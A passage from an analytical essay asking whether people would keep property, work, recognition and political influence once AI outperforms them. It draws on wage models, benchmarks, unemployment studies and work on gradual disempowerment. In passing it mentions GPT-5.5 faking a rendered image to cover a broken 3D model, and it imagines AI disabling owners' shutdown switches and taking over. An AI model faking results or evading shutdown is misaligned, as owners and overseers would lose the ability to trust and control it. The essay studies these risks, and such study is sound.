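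This doesn't help people who start without capital. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises the worry that everyone would have equally good AI advisers and earn the same return, so fortunes would keep their relative sizes forever. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) sorts the proposed remedies by how much control they give people. A basic income gives them cash, and a sovereign wealth fund holds shares on their behalf. Only "universal basic capital", which gives each person their own shares, clearly gives an individual something to own.

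Owners who live off their capital would still fall behind AI systems that reinvest everything. Suppose capital earns 20% a year and an owner spends a quarter of his return. His fund grows by 15% a year, which makes him over a million times richer in a century. If all other wealth grows by 20% a year, his share of the total shrinks to about one seventieth of what it was.

People meet Nussbaum's threshold once they have enough, so the smaller share wouldn't matter for bread or medicine, but it would matter for land, because nobody can make more of it in a given place. A flat that houses one pensioner could hold several hundred server racks. If the law taxed each plot on what its most profitable user could earn from it, the pensioner might lose his home within a year, even though the tax treated humans and machines alike. He would need a rule that favoured humans, such as an exemption for the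 home a person lives in.

Equal rights could also hurt people who trade with much cleverer partners. Many legal systems let children cancel contracts they were too young to judge. Courts could protect adults from superintelligent sellers in the same way, but this would give adults roughly the legal status of minors, and businesses are reluctant to deal with anyone who can cancel a contract later.

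### Whether the title would last

A title to a house has value only while courts, police and neighbours respect it. Likewise, a ban on unwarranted searches and seizures means little if nobody can enforce it against the AI systems that do the policing. Bostrom and Shulman point out that if wars, revolutions and expropriations kept happening at historical intervals, but on digital timescales, a person would have to survive an implausible number of them in a normal lifespan. A country that has one such upheaval every century would have one every five weeks if its society ran a thousand times faster, or 800 in an 80-year life. Even if humans had only a 1% chance of losing their property in each upheaval, the chance of keeping a house through all 800 would be about one in 3,000.

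A thousandfold speedup is probably too high an estimate, since armies still have to move and power stations take time to build. At ten times today's speed, there would be eight upheavals and a 92% chance of keeping the house. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that human security requires "ultra-stable peace and socioeconomic protections", which no human society has yet maintained for long.

In 2025 and 2026, writers on AI debated whether human property could be stable. *Give AIs a stake in the future* argues that once AIs outcompete people, humanity's entire stake depends on today's laws, contracts and property rights surviving. Without them, people couldn't collect dividends and governments couldn't tax AIs to pay for a basic income.

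In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi makes the most developed argument that property would survive. Assadi works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI labs, and wants AIs to own property under the same law as humans. The main example is Alaska, where property is worth roughly a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it, and would easily win a war. Assadi thinks the biggest reason they don't is that everyone else would then fear being next and stop working and investing.

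After 1917, the Bolsheviks confiscated almost all land and factories in Russia. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi says that industrial output then fell by 80% and the population of Moscow and Petrograd by almost 60%. The country was also fighting a civil war, so confiscation can't explain the whole decline.

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, also want AIs to have property and contract rights, but they expect peace to come from trade in which AIs still want to hire humans. Assadi's argument doesn't depend on humans being useful or AIs being kind. If it worked, AIs would leave the old man's house alone to protect their own property, so his title wouldn't depend on their favour.

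Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, objects that Alaskans produce things and idle humans wouldn't. AIs could agree to rob only those who produce nothing, so productive AIs would have nothing to fear. Assadi answers that AIs, like young voters who support pensions, know they may become obsolete and will want to keep their savings. AIs wouldn't have this fear if engineers could upgrade them forever, but Assadi asks why engineers couldn't upgrade humans too. Filan replies that an AI is much easier to inspect and alter than a brain. That seems right for humans who want to keep their current brains.

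AIs could still limit that protection to machines. Assadi doubts they would, because AIs and humans would have worked together for years in mixed organisations. This argument assumes that AI improves gradually. A single AI that overtook everyone within days would not need anyone's trust, and Assadi puts the chance of runaway improvement through software alone at 5–10%. In January 2026, Assadi cited the best systems' struggles to book flights as evidence that AI's skills were uneven, but this example has dated quickly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 89.3% on a test of ordinary computer use.

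Some historical precedents are worse than Alaska. Assadi accepts that British settlers in Tasmania took everything from a people who shared no legal system with them. The Cherokee case is more troubling for the argument, because the Cherokees had taken up modern farming and made treaties with the federal government, which stripped them of their land anyway. Assadi says this harmed Americans greatly, since other tribes then had less reason to trust their offers. But that harm did not stop the government from taking the land, and white Americans went on buying and selling land without much fear that they would be next.

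A reply under *On owning galaxies* suggests that people's property might also last if AI follows its developer's written instructions, as it largely does now, and those instructions tell it to respect property. An AI that aimed directly at the moral good might instead redistribute everything. The old man would probably still get an adequate share, but he might not get to keep his house.

Trammell and Ho describe a blunter safeguard, fitting machines with switches that let their human owners shut them down or even destroy them. The switches would give owners a threat similar to the one workers have today when they can strike. An AI that was better at security than any human might learn to disable them. Trammell and Ho also doubt that the outlook is so bleak, because nearly every rich country makes large payments to people whose labour has little market value. A reader commenting on *Give AIs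 a stake in the future* replies that groups that lose all their economic power rarely keep their political power. *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk* similarly argues that a basic income would supply money but not power.

### What an hour of human work would be worth

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, models wages in an economy where AI can do all valuable work, given enough computing power, or compute. Restrepo, an economist at Yale who also sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, assumes that compute keeps growing without limit. Employers can then choose between a person and a machine for any task, so in the long run

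wage ≤ price of a unit of compute × units of compute needed to do the same work.

Nobody would pay a person more than it costs to have AI do the same work. Wages don't fall to zero, because compute used to write advertisements can't also design power stations, and a person who writes the advertisements frees that compute for other work. People earn the most by switching to whichever of their skills takes the most compute to copy.

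The Remote Labor Index, which tests whether AI agents can complete paid freelance projects such as designing a ring or animating an advertisement, gives a rough example of how AI could limit human pay. Its 240 projects were worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, says professionals needed an average of 28.9 hours per project, so they earned about $21 an hour. In one round of the test, the strongest model had a budget of $150 per project. If AI could do every project well for $150, human pay for the same work could not exceed about $5.20 an hour. If the cost fell to $15, the limit would be about 52 cents an hour.

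Restrepo finds that total wages would buy more than they did before AGI. If one worker in a hundred moved to a zone without AI and worked as people do now, they would produce as much as they used to. If that was more than they earned outside, the economy could gain from the move, and in a competitive market it would already have happened. Workers as a group therefore can't earn less than they did before, although an individual worker, such as an illustrator, can.

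This argument assumes that only labour and compute are scarce. A zone without AI would also need land and energy, and would have to bid against AI for them. Restrepo expects AI to make more of both available, and says people's combined income from wages and land would still rise because people own the land. But land on Earth is limited, so much depends on who owns it, and the model assumes that people do. Kulveit, in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, complains that economists often write about this future as though some numbers would change but the structure of society would not.

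Even if wages rose, they would become a negligible part of the economy. In the model, labour's share of income can't exceed

human compute ÷ (machine compute + human compute),

where human compute is what it would take to replicate everyone's work. Restrepo cites estimates of up to 10¹⁸ operations a second for one brain and as many as 10⁵⁴ for all the computers that might exist in the long run. For 8.2 billion people, labour's share would then be less than one part in 10²⁶.

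In Korinek and Suh's earlier model, from *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), wages rise at first and then fall sharply once automation passes a certain point. Wages could collapse well before AI can do everything, because too many workers would be competing for the tasks that still need people.

### Paid work at the end of 2026

AI is still some way from that point but is approaching it quickly. The Remote Labor Index measures how often human judges rate an agent's work at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the test in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In the latest results, published by Anthropic in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, Claude Opus 5.5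 reached 21.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 20.8%.

The judges have to be human because AI judges are too generous. One automated judge rated GPT-5.5's success at nearly three times the true figure. In a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of the room, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was malformed.

A high score wouldn't mean that AI could replace freelancers altogether. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) notes that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, while most jobs also involve working out what needs doing. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees.

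The freelance market has already changed in the direction the wage model predicts. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang, who followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand for the kinds of work most exposed to AI fell by about 7% after ChatGPT appeared. Education, job history and client ratings together became 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired, while the hourly rate became more useful. Clients seem to give less weight to skill when a machine can imitate it. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours in projects that involve AI, so some freelancers are gaining, at least for now.

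### Customers who want a human

Restrepo doubts the common claim that some jobs will always need a human touch, and asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if a tireless team of superhuman ones were available, or deny a sick child the best possible diagnosis because a machine made it. In the model, enough extra compute makes up for whatever a machine lacks. Restaurants and theatres might still employ people, but only because human labour would cost less than the compute.

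This argument is persuasive about medicine, where the patient mainly wants to get well, but weaker where the customer is paying specifically for a human to do the work. A couple may want the priest who baptised them to conduct their wedding, and a machine could not be that priest, however much compute it used. Wages for such work could exceed Restrepo's ceiling and rise as customers grew richer. Most of those customers would be human, though, and their money would come from capital or a basic income. If people lost their property, workers such as singing teachers would soon lose their customers.

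Nussbaum's list includes the right to seek employment on an equal basis with others, which doesn't guarantee that anyone will find it. If machines did nearly everything, this right could be formally met even if every human applicant were turned away. Access to the remaining jobs might also be less equal than it is today. In 1971 an American appeals court ruled that passengers' preference for women did not entitle the airline Pan Am to refuse to hire Celio Diaz as a cabin attendant. The court reasoned that an airline's business was to transport people safely, and that a pleasant atmosphere was secondary. That reasoning would be much harder to use if customers hired people chiefly for being pleasant human company, because employers could more plausibly say that a worker's age, looks or sex was part of what they were selling.

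### What people lose besides the pay

The classic study of life without work took place in Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory closed around 1930. In *Marienthal* (1933), Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel found that about three quarters of the village's 478 families lived on unemployment payments. The researchers collected diaries of how people spent the day, visited homes, checked library records and secretly timed people walking down the main street. Villagers had more time to read and the library stopped charging for loans, but borrowing fell by about half between 1929 and 1931. Men walked more slowly than women and stopped more often, and many could barely say what they had done between breakfast and lunch. The women still had households to run, and their days remained more structured.

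The villagers were also poor, and some were hungry, so the Marienthal study can't separate the effects of losing work from those of losing money. Jahoda later argued that a job provides five things besides pay: a structure for the day, contact with people outside the family, a share in a common purpose, status, and regular activity. Later research supports the idea that lost income is only part of the harm. Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann's *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?* (1998) followed German men over several years and found that losing a job reduced their satisfaction with life far more than the lost income could explain. Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser's *Unemployment Impairs Mental Health* (2009) pooled more than 300 studies and found that about 34% of unemployed people had psychological problems, compared with 16% of people with jobs. The damage was smaller in countries with generous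 unemployment protection.

An experiment in a refugee camp comes closer to the old man's situation, because aid agencies feed and house the residents, who have few chances to work. For *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), Reshmaan Hussam, Erin Kelley and colleagues randomly divided 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh into a group with paid work, a group that received the same money without working, and a control group. Paid work improved mental well-being substantially more than the cash alone did. When the researchers offered the workers a chance to continue for a while without pay, 66% were willing.

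Recent trials of unconditional cash in richer countries instead tested what people do when they have more money and can still get jobs. In the largest American trial, Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, and 2,000 others $50 a month. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024) reports that the first group worked between one and two hours a week less than the second, and spent most of the freed time on leisure. A companion paper, *Does Income Affect Health?* (2024), reports that the first group's stress and mental distress fell in the first year, but the improvement had faded by the second year.

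A German trial paid 122 people who lived alone €1,200 a month for three years. They went on working about 40 hours a week, the same as the comparison group, and became more satisfied with their lives. Finland gave 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month in 2017 and 2018. In the second year they worked about six days more than other unemployed people, although a change in the benefit rules may explain some of that, and recipients who answered a survey were happier. So a steady income doesn't seem to make people idle or miserable. But recipients in both trials lived among people with jobs and knew the payments would end, so the trials can't show how anyone would live if there were no jobs.

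Some of the harm of unemployment might disappear if nobody had a job. Andrew Clark's *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (2003) found that unemployment hurt British people less when more of those around them were unemployed too. *Changing Identity* (2014), by Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb, found that Germans who went straight from long unemployment into retirement became markedly happier, though their days hardly changed. This was apparently because nobody expects a pensioner to work. In a world run by AI, everyone might count as retired. An old person would fit that role easily after a working life that other people remember, but an eighteen-year-old would enter it without ever having worked.

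### Recognition without a wage

Restrepo ends by observing that work used to give people the sense that others would miss them if they stopped. If half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in a world with AGI "we would not be missed." This is probably right about living standards. But Nussbaum's item requires only mutual recognition among fellow workers, who needn't be keeping an economy going. The members of a choir, for example, would miss their only two tenors if they left.

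Voluntary work, civic work and crafts could therefore supply some of what a job does. Jahoda accepted that clubs and churches could each meet some of the same needs, but thought that only a job met them all while giving people so strong a reason to turn up. In *The Need for Work* (2010), Karsten Paul and Bernad Batinic surveyed 998 Germans and found that even unskilled manual workers reported more of Jahoda's five benefits than unemployed people did. Students, pensioners and others outside the labour market also reported lower levels of these benefits than people with jobs, although many of them could presumably have joined more clubs. But the survey took place in a society that arranges much of its week around paid work, and people in a society without jobs might put more effort into activities such as choirs.

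A more encouraging result comes from Marienthal itself. In 2020 the Austrian employment service began offering a guaranteed job to everyone in the municipality, now called Gramatneusiedl, who had been out of work for a year. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner randomly chose who started first and compared them with those still waiting. *Employing the Unemployed of Marienthal* (2022) reports gains in income, social status, contact with others, daily structure and a sense of common purpose. The people who took the jobs felt recognised even though officials had created the jobs because people needed work.

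However, the participants were paid, and their neighbours had a use for what they did. In the old man's world, a machine could have mended the same chair better and faster. People might still value the chair because his granddaughter mended it, as they value a jumper that a friend has knitted. If she joined a workshop where others taught her, criticised her joints and relied on her to finish her half of a table, she would be using her reason among fellow workers who recognised it. The workshop could buy timber, tools and a building cheaply, but it would also depend on members choosing to keep coming without pay, even when it was inconvenient.

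## Taking part in political decisions

The workshop may need a permit for its building, and the old man can keep his house only if tax and inheritance laws allow it. The political half of Nussbaum's tenth item requires that each person be able to take part "effectively" in the political choices that govern their life, including how such rules are made.

Suppose the old man's district votes on the dam every spring. Voting is easy, the count is honest and nine in ten people turn out, but AI systems then build whatever they would have built without the vote. These people don't take part effectively. People can take part effectively and still lose, as the losers of a fair election do, but the outcome must be one that would have changed if enough people had voted differently.

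High turnout could hide the failure. Nussbaum infers that people in the Indian state of Gujarat have the political capability from their high rate of political participation, and says this is hard to establish any other way. Her inference is reasonable in Gujarat, where votes decide who holds office, but it would be wrong in the old man's district.

Nussbaum holds that political rights must be equal, so "an ample minimum" of them isn't enough. Her examples of unequal rights include a system that gives women half as many votes as men, and a country where Christians get their holy day off but an employer can fire Jews and Seventh Day Adventists for refusing to work on Saturdays. An AI government therefore wouldn't meet her standard if it gave humans a modest say but gave other members of the same political community a larger one. This raises the question of whether digital minds would be members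 too.

### Outvoted by digital minds

If digital minds could vote, they might soon outnumber human voters. Shulman and Bostrom point out that democratic principles would entitle such a majority to political control, including control over welfare payments and the system of property rights. The arithmetic is simple:

human share of the vote = humans ÷ (humans + digital voters).

Eight billion humans among a trillion digital voters would have about 0.8% of the vote, or four seats in a parliament of 500. If digital minds started out equal in number to humans, they would need only seven doublings to reach a trillion. Humans could then settle a question only if they all voted the same way and the digital voters split more evenly than 50.4% to 49.6%.

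Digital minds might also want to vote more often than humans do. If elections were held every four years, a mind that ran a thousand times faster than ours would experience 4,000 years between them. To vote once every four years of its own time, it would need an election about every day and a half, a schedule few humans could keep up with.

Dilution may not break Nussbaum's rule, because every human would still have the same vote as everyone else. If some digital minds cared about herons and others about electricity, the old man might be on the winning side as often as anyone. But if the digital minds voted as a bloc, humans would be a permanent minority. Catholics in Northern Ireland could vote for its parliament, but the Unionist party governed continuously from 1921 to 1972. Copies of a single mind would probably agree with one another much more than Unionists did.

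Shulman and Bostrom expect that if people could duplicate themselves, constitutions would change to stop anyone from winning elections by paying for the most clones, perhaps by making people share their voting power with their copies. The same rule could apply to digital minds, so that a mind would gain no voting power by making a million copies of itself. But the rule wouldn't cover new minds that weren't copies of anyone. It would also become harder to defend as the copies lived apart and grew different, because a copy with its own friends and opinions could fairly complain about having a millionth of a vote. That complaint is supported by a principle Shulman and Bostrom put forward, that two beings alike in functioning and experience have the same moral status however they came into existence.

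The other way to avoid dilution is to let only humans vote, which Nussbaum's requirement of human parents would allow. But if giving a woman half a vote insults her, giving no vote to a digital mind that lives under the same laws presumably insults it too. Shulman and Bostrom consider the defence that communities may favour those closest to them, but note that an AI colleague or adviser may be closer to us than a distant human stranger. They also ask whether human privilege would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. I think the comparison is fair for digital minds very like our own, but weaker for minds built so differently that nobody knows what they are owed.

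In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) imagines a mixed civilisation in which AI systems have most of the control because they have moral status and large numbers. This arrangement might be just once it existed, but Bales observes that this wouldn't make it desirable beforehand, while people were still deciding whether to create those systems. If humanity wanted to keep its political influence without denying a vote to AI systems with moral status, it would have to be careful about how many of them it created.

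### States that no longer need people

People could also lose their influence while every voter was still human. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues explain how this could happen without a coup or any plot by AI. The part of their argument that concerns states runs roughly as follows:

1. States serve their citizens partly because citizens vote and partly because states need them. They need people to work, pay taxes, serve as soldiers and officials, and obey most laws without being forced to.
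2. This need helped to bring about political rights. States that wanted skilled workers and motivated armies had reason to build schools and to give more people a say.
3. AI could do the work, produce the taxable profits, staff the police and the army, and draft and apply the laws.
4. Competition with other states, and the promise of cheaper administration, would push governments to let it.
5. A government that no longer needed its citizens would lose little by ignoring them, and they would have few ways to make it stop.

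Elections could continue throughout. Politicians would still officially make the decisions, but they would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing laws meant.

The step about soldiers is perhaps the most important, because it concerns the last resort. A government that relies on human troops can't do too much harm to their families, and soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. Machines might not refuse, and good enough surveillance could break up a protest before it began. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) explains why commanders would replace soldiers anyway. AI systems would be faster and possibly cheaper than human operators, so keeping the humans might look irresponsible. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, a forum post, calls autonomous weapons, surveillance and production without workers a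 more fundamental threat to democracy than deepfakes, because they change what gives democratic institutions their power.

The evidence about taxes is more mixed. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models the 27 countries of the European Union, using national accounts and tax data from 2023. In the main version of the model, automation raises output and wages, but labour's share of income falls and the tax base erodes. To keep spending the same share of national income, a government would have to find revenue elsewhere, most obviously by taxing the profits from automation. A state could therefore rely less on its workers for revenue even as their wages rose.

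States that live off oil, which political scientists call rentier states, show what might follow. Kulveit and colleagues use them as evidence that governments become less responsive when they don't need to tax their people. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI by the token (a small unit of text that language models process), makes the same comparison, but it wrongly includes Saudi Arabia and Oman among states where most citizens live in abject poverty. Many citizens of those two countries live comfortably on what the state provides, yet Saudis still don't elect a national parliament. This makes the two countries a closer parallel to a preserved humanity than poor ones would be. Norway is a counterexample, since it was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, although it also kept taxing its workers.

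*Position* proposes that governments pass a token tax soon, before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. The money could help people who had lost their wages, but a government that lived on a token tax would lose that incentive too, which is what the paper warns about. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a similar problem with redistribution in general, in which citizens who live on state payments lose their economic leverage over the state and become dependent on it.

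Citizens might then lose the ability to object as well as the power to do so, or in Nussbaum's terms, the internal capability as well as the combined one. In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), Subramanyam Sahoo argues that each decision that bypasses people leaves them less practised in judgement, until they no longer have the expertise or social standing to contest what AI systems decide, even though they keep their voting rights and formal authority. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) adds that AI could change how easy it is to take part and make institutions worse at registering what the public wants. For example, if anyone can generate a million letters against a dam overnight, officials learn very little from a letter a resident wrote himself.

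### Whether humans as a whole would lose power

The most detailed reply is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on a forum. It accepts that states might stop serving most of their citizens, but argues that there is no reason to expect all humans to lose power if AI systems do what their owners want. Power would collect with capital owners, executives and officials. The few dozen people who ran the leading states and AI companies could ask a truthful AI whether they were about to lose control, and they would be few enough to reach an agreement. The notes include a guess that a loss of power by all humans, with AI still reliably doing what people want, is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that does not reliably do what people want.

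*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes how a government could use AI to gain control at its people's expense, but also argues that control isn't zero-sum, so government and people could lose it together. According to Qureshi, Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought thinks a small elite could end up in charge without a coup, as inequality grew and people became less able to understand what was happening.

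The reply matters a great deal for predicting who will hold power, but less for the tenth item, because the old man takes no more part in a decision made by forty strangers in another country than in one made by a machine. The strangers would be easier to understand, though, and they might eventually quarrel and need allies.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also questions why handing decisions to AI should be bad. It argues that humans are selfish and often incompetent, and compares leaving large decisions to them with letting a ten-year-old make them. The comparison is imperfect, because a ten-year-old will grow up and get the vote. Still, if the AI had good values, people may well get more of what they want by stepping aside. But Sharma and colleagues distinguish between a world that matches a person's values and a person's capacity to perceive, evaluate and respond to the world. A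 wise AI government could supply the first without the second, and Nussbaum's item is closer to the second.

Perhaps AI could help people take part instead. The same notes suggest giving everyone an AI that represents their political interests. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) considers a milder version, in which AI tells people when lawmakers are dealing with something that concerns them. This could be a real improvement on the present, when most people learn about a dam only once construction starts, but it would help only if they could still influence the decision. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* predicts that law will become a key way to protect human participation from competitive pressure. People would probably have to pass such laws while states still depended on people.

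Writers disagree about how urgent this is. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* recommends leaving most of the work until later, because a slow process gives people time to understand it and powerful AI could help them respond. If Sahoo is right, people would lose the abilities they need to respond while they waited. Both could be right about different stages, since a country whose workers can still strike is much better placed to respond than one whose workers lost that power two generations ago. Sienicki and Sienicki call disempowerment permanent only when people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it, so the term wouldn't apply to a country that could still vote to take back its old powers.

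*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* raises a different objection: the argument assumes that institutions already answer to people well enough to correct themselves, which may be too optimistic. Many people today live under governments they can't remove. They already fall below Nussbaum's threshold, so they would have less to lose, but they would also be less able to defend themselves.

### What kind of power people would have lost

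Bales distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment. A well-supplied humanity wouldn't suffer all of them. Domination is being under someone's illegitimate power. Incapacitation is losing the ability to build a good daily life, with food, friends and something worth doing. Disenfranchisement is humanity losing influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

AI systems could gain a great deal of power without causing the first two. A researcher who cures cancer becomes more powerful, and the patients become more able to live as they like. A basketball coach has power over the players, but with their consent and for their good, so it doesn't disempower them. A preserved humanity mostly escapes incapacitation, because its needs are securely provided for. It might also escape domination in the active sense that Bales concentrates on, where someone uses the power they have. An AI has reason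 to control people if it needs their labour or if their resistance could threaten it. If it were far more capable than humans, neither might be true, so it might not try to control them.

Disenfranchisement is the remaining form of disempowerment, and people can be disenfranchised while living pleasant lives and being left alone. Bales thinks the case for expecting the radical forms depends on speculative claims, such as that AI systems will have goals vast enough to make them seek nearly everything. AI predominance makes disenfranchisement much more likely by definition, because under it AI systems already make the decisions that shape the world.

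### Which decisions govern a life

Nussbaum's political capability covers only the choices that govern one's own life, not the whole future of civilisation. Bales describes a future in which humans control most of Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. He counts this as disenfranchisement, though he allows that some would not call it disempowerment. By Nussbaum's wording, a person on Earth would have lost very little, because nothing AI systems do ten thousand light years away can affect them for at least ten thousand years. However, what AI systems do around the Sun could cut off that person's sunlight within a decade.

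A person's claim to a say in a decision depends on whether it affects them. Some decisions are internal to a human community, such as the school's opening hours, the day of the market or where to plant an orchard. AI systems could easily leave these to a town council, and if they really did, its members would have an effective say in a fair amount of what governs their lives. Other decisions concern the community's surroundings, such as how much water comes down the river, how warm the planet gets, how many children people may have and where the boundary runs. The second kind can undo the first. A council might spend ten years on an orchard that a new reservoir then floods, and no decision it made about the orchard could prevent that.

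One can object that no community has ever controlled its surroundings. The people of Vanuatu, a small island country in the Pacific, can't vote in the countries whose emissions are raising the sea around them, yet it would be odd to conclude that they have no political capability. But Vanuatu has a seat at the United Nations, and it led the campaign to bring the question of states' climate obligations before the International Court of Justice, which found in 2025 that states have legal duties to protect the climate. The ruling hasn't stopped the sea from rising, but it shows that people can have some say over their surroundings without controlling them, provided that somebody has to hear their case. A human town that had full authority over its orchard but couldn't contest the reservoir would have less say over its surroundings than Vanuatu has. Whether humans could govern their own territory,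 or have AI guardians who had to answer to them, depends on arrangements that don't exist yet.

### One vote among millions

A sceptic might say that the old man never had much influence to lose. The chance that a single vote decides a national election is tiny. Suppose every result between 45% and 55% for one side is equally likely. Then, roughly,

chance of casting the deciding vote = 10 ÷ number of voters.

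In a country with 100 million voters, one person's vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding an election. If that counts as effective participation, it seems strange to mourn its loss. If it doesn't, nearly everyone in a large democracy already falls below Nussbaum's threshold.

Part of the answer is that citizens do more than vote. They can stand for office, sue the water board or persuade their neighbours, and a few people change the law this way. But most people never do, and the sceptic could reply that they have no more effect than before.

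Voters decide as a group. No one voter can remove the government, but if three voters in a hundred change their minds, a close election goes the other way. A voter can be one of those three and can try to persuade the other two. Under an AI that ignores elections, it would make no difference how many people changed their minds. The same would be true if hundreds of billions of digital voters always voted together, since eight billion humans could not outvote them.

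This is consistent with Nussbaum's view that capabilities belong to individuals first. Each person has the ability to join others in making a decision, even though nobody can use it alone. Bales links disenfranchisement to the loss of what philosophers call power-with, the ability to act with others towards shared ends. Similarly, no singer can perform an eight-part piece alone, but each member of a choir loses something if it closes.

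Individual influence and joint influence can therefore move in opposite directions. In a village of 300 voters, the same formula gives the old man about a one in thirty chance of deciding where the orchard goes, far better odds than he ever had in a general election. If the AI systems leave such matters to the village, he will have more personal influence over public decisions than most people have today. But he and his neighbours will still have no influence over the reservoir, even if they all vote against it.

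## Arrangements that might give humans standing

If a village votes unanimously against a reservoir and the AI systems build it anyway, a second vote won't help. The villagers need an arrangement that obliges the AI systems to answer them. They could have a representative or govern their own territory. Engineers could design AI to protect human power, or people could keep AI from becoming strong enough to overrule them.

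### Guardians for people who are outmatched

Nussbaum would let a surrogate vote on behalf of a severely disabled person, and the surrogate could use other capabilities for that person too. This fits her criticism that John Rawls equates personhood with rationality, which makes it hard to explain why people with mental disabilities are equal citizens (Nussbaum 2003).

However, the old man doesn't have the problem that a surrogate solves. Someone with a very severe impairment may have no view about whom to vote for, so the surrogate's choice doesn't override anything. The old man has firm views about the dam but knows little hydrology. *Supported Voting* (2021) sorts people by what prevents them from voting. One group, which includes poor readers and people with severe anxiety, is held back by stigma or a lack of adjustments. They may need a simpler ballot or a quiet room, but they don't need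 a surrogate. The old man is closer to this group, because he can vote for himself once somebody has explained the flood tables to him.

Competent adults have had surrogates before, with poor results. In *Government* (1820), James Mill argued that women needed no vote because the interests of their fathers or husbands included theirs. Many husbands probably did vote with their wives in mind, but a wife who disagreed could do nothing about it. In 2008 a California court put the singer Britney Spears under a conservatorship. For most of the next 13 years her father controlled her money and much of her private life, while she recorded albums and performed for years in Las Vegas. A judge ended the arrangement in 2021, after Spears denounced it in court.

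Guardianship might restore part of both halves of the tenth item, because a guardian could defend people's water supply or title deeds before a tribunal. It would do little for practical reason, and a guardian who decided everything would weaken it. Guardianship avoids dependence on favour only if the guardian must answer to a court that the ward can reach and that can follow what the guardian is doing. The judge in Los Angeles could read the accounts, but a human judge might not be able to follow what an AI guardian is doing.

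People who are merely outmatched would probably do better as clients than as wards. Someone with a tax lawyer may understand little of what the lawyer does, but can still give instructions or hire a different one. Humans could likewise hire rival AI advocates, compare their advice and dismiss the ones that served them badly. This would work only if the AI systems on the other side had to listen to the advocates.

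### Citizens or a separate people

In *Zoopolis* (2011), the philosophers Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka ask what political status animals should have among humans, who are much more powerful. They think domesticated animals should be citizens. Humans brought dogs and cows into their society and bred them to depend on it, so these animals are now members, and the rules should take account of what they want, as far as people who know them can tell. Wild animals should count as sovereign communities. They mostly manage by themselves, so humans should leave them their territory and limit the harm they cause there, for example by routing roads around it. Humans may help in a disaster if the help doesn't undermine the animals' ability to run their own lives. Pigeons and other wild animals that live among humans would be denizens, with a right to stay but without full membership.

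Humans under AI could have any of these positions. As citizens of a mixed society, they would have a say about the reservoir, but digital minds might heavily outvote them. As a sovereign people, they would decide fewer matters but have the final word on those. Donaldson and Kymlicka's reasoning suggests that citizenship would suit a population that had forgotten how to run a waterworks, because it would resemble domesticated animals and leaving it to govern itself would be closer to abandonment. A community that still ran its own waterworks would have a good claim to sovereignty.

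A self-governing territory could restore more of the central capabilities than a guardian could. Its members would make its laws, and if it kept most AI out, it would need its own surgeons, builders and teachers. People would then have work that others relied on and plans whose success affected other people too. But they would get worse medicine. If they imported AI medicine, they would need fewer human surgeons and would depend on its supplier. The Amish make such choices case by case, but they can use ordinary hospitals where the staff understand them, and their country's laws protect them.

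A boundary wouldn't solve the problem of the river either. Donaldson and Kymlicka ask humans to limit the harm they cause to wild animals across the boundary. A human territory would need a similar treaty about water, heat and sunlight, and AI systems would have to keep to it for as long as the territory existed.

### Evidence from Indigenous self-government

The closest evidence on whether self-government helps people who live beside a much stronger power comes from Indigenous nations in North America. The comparison is only about power, because Indigenous people were never less able than the settlers who took their land, and they governed themselves long before the settlers came.

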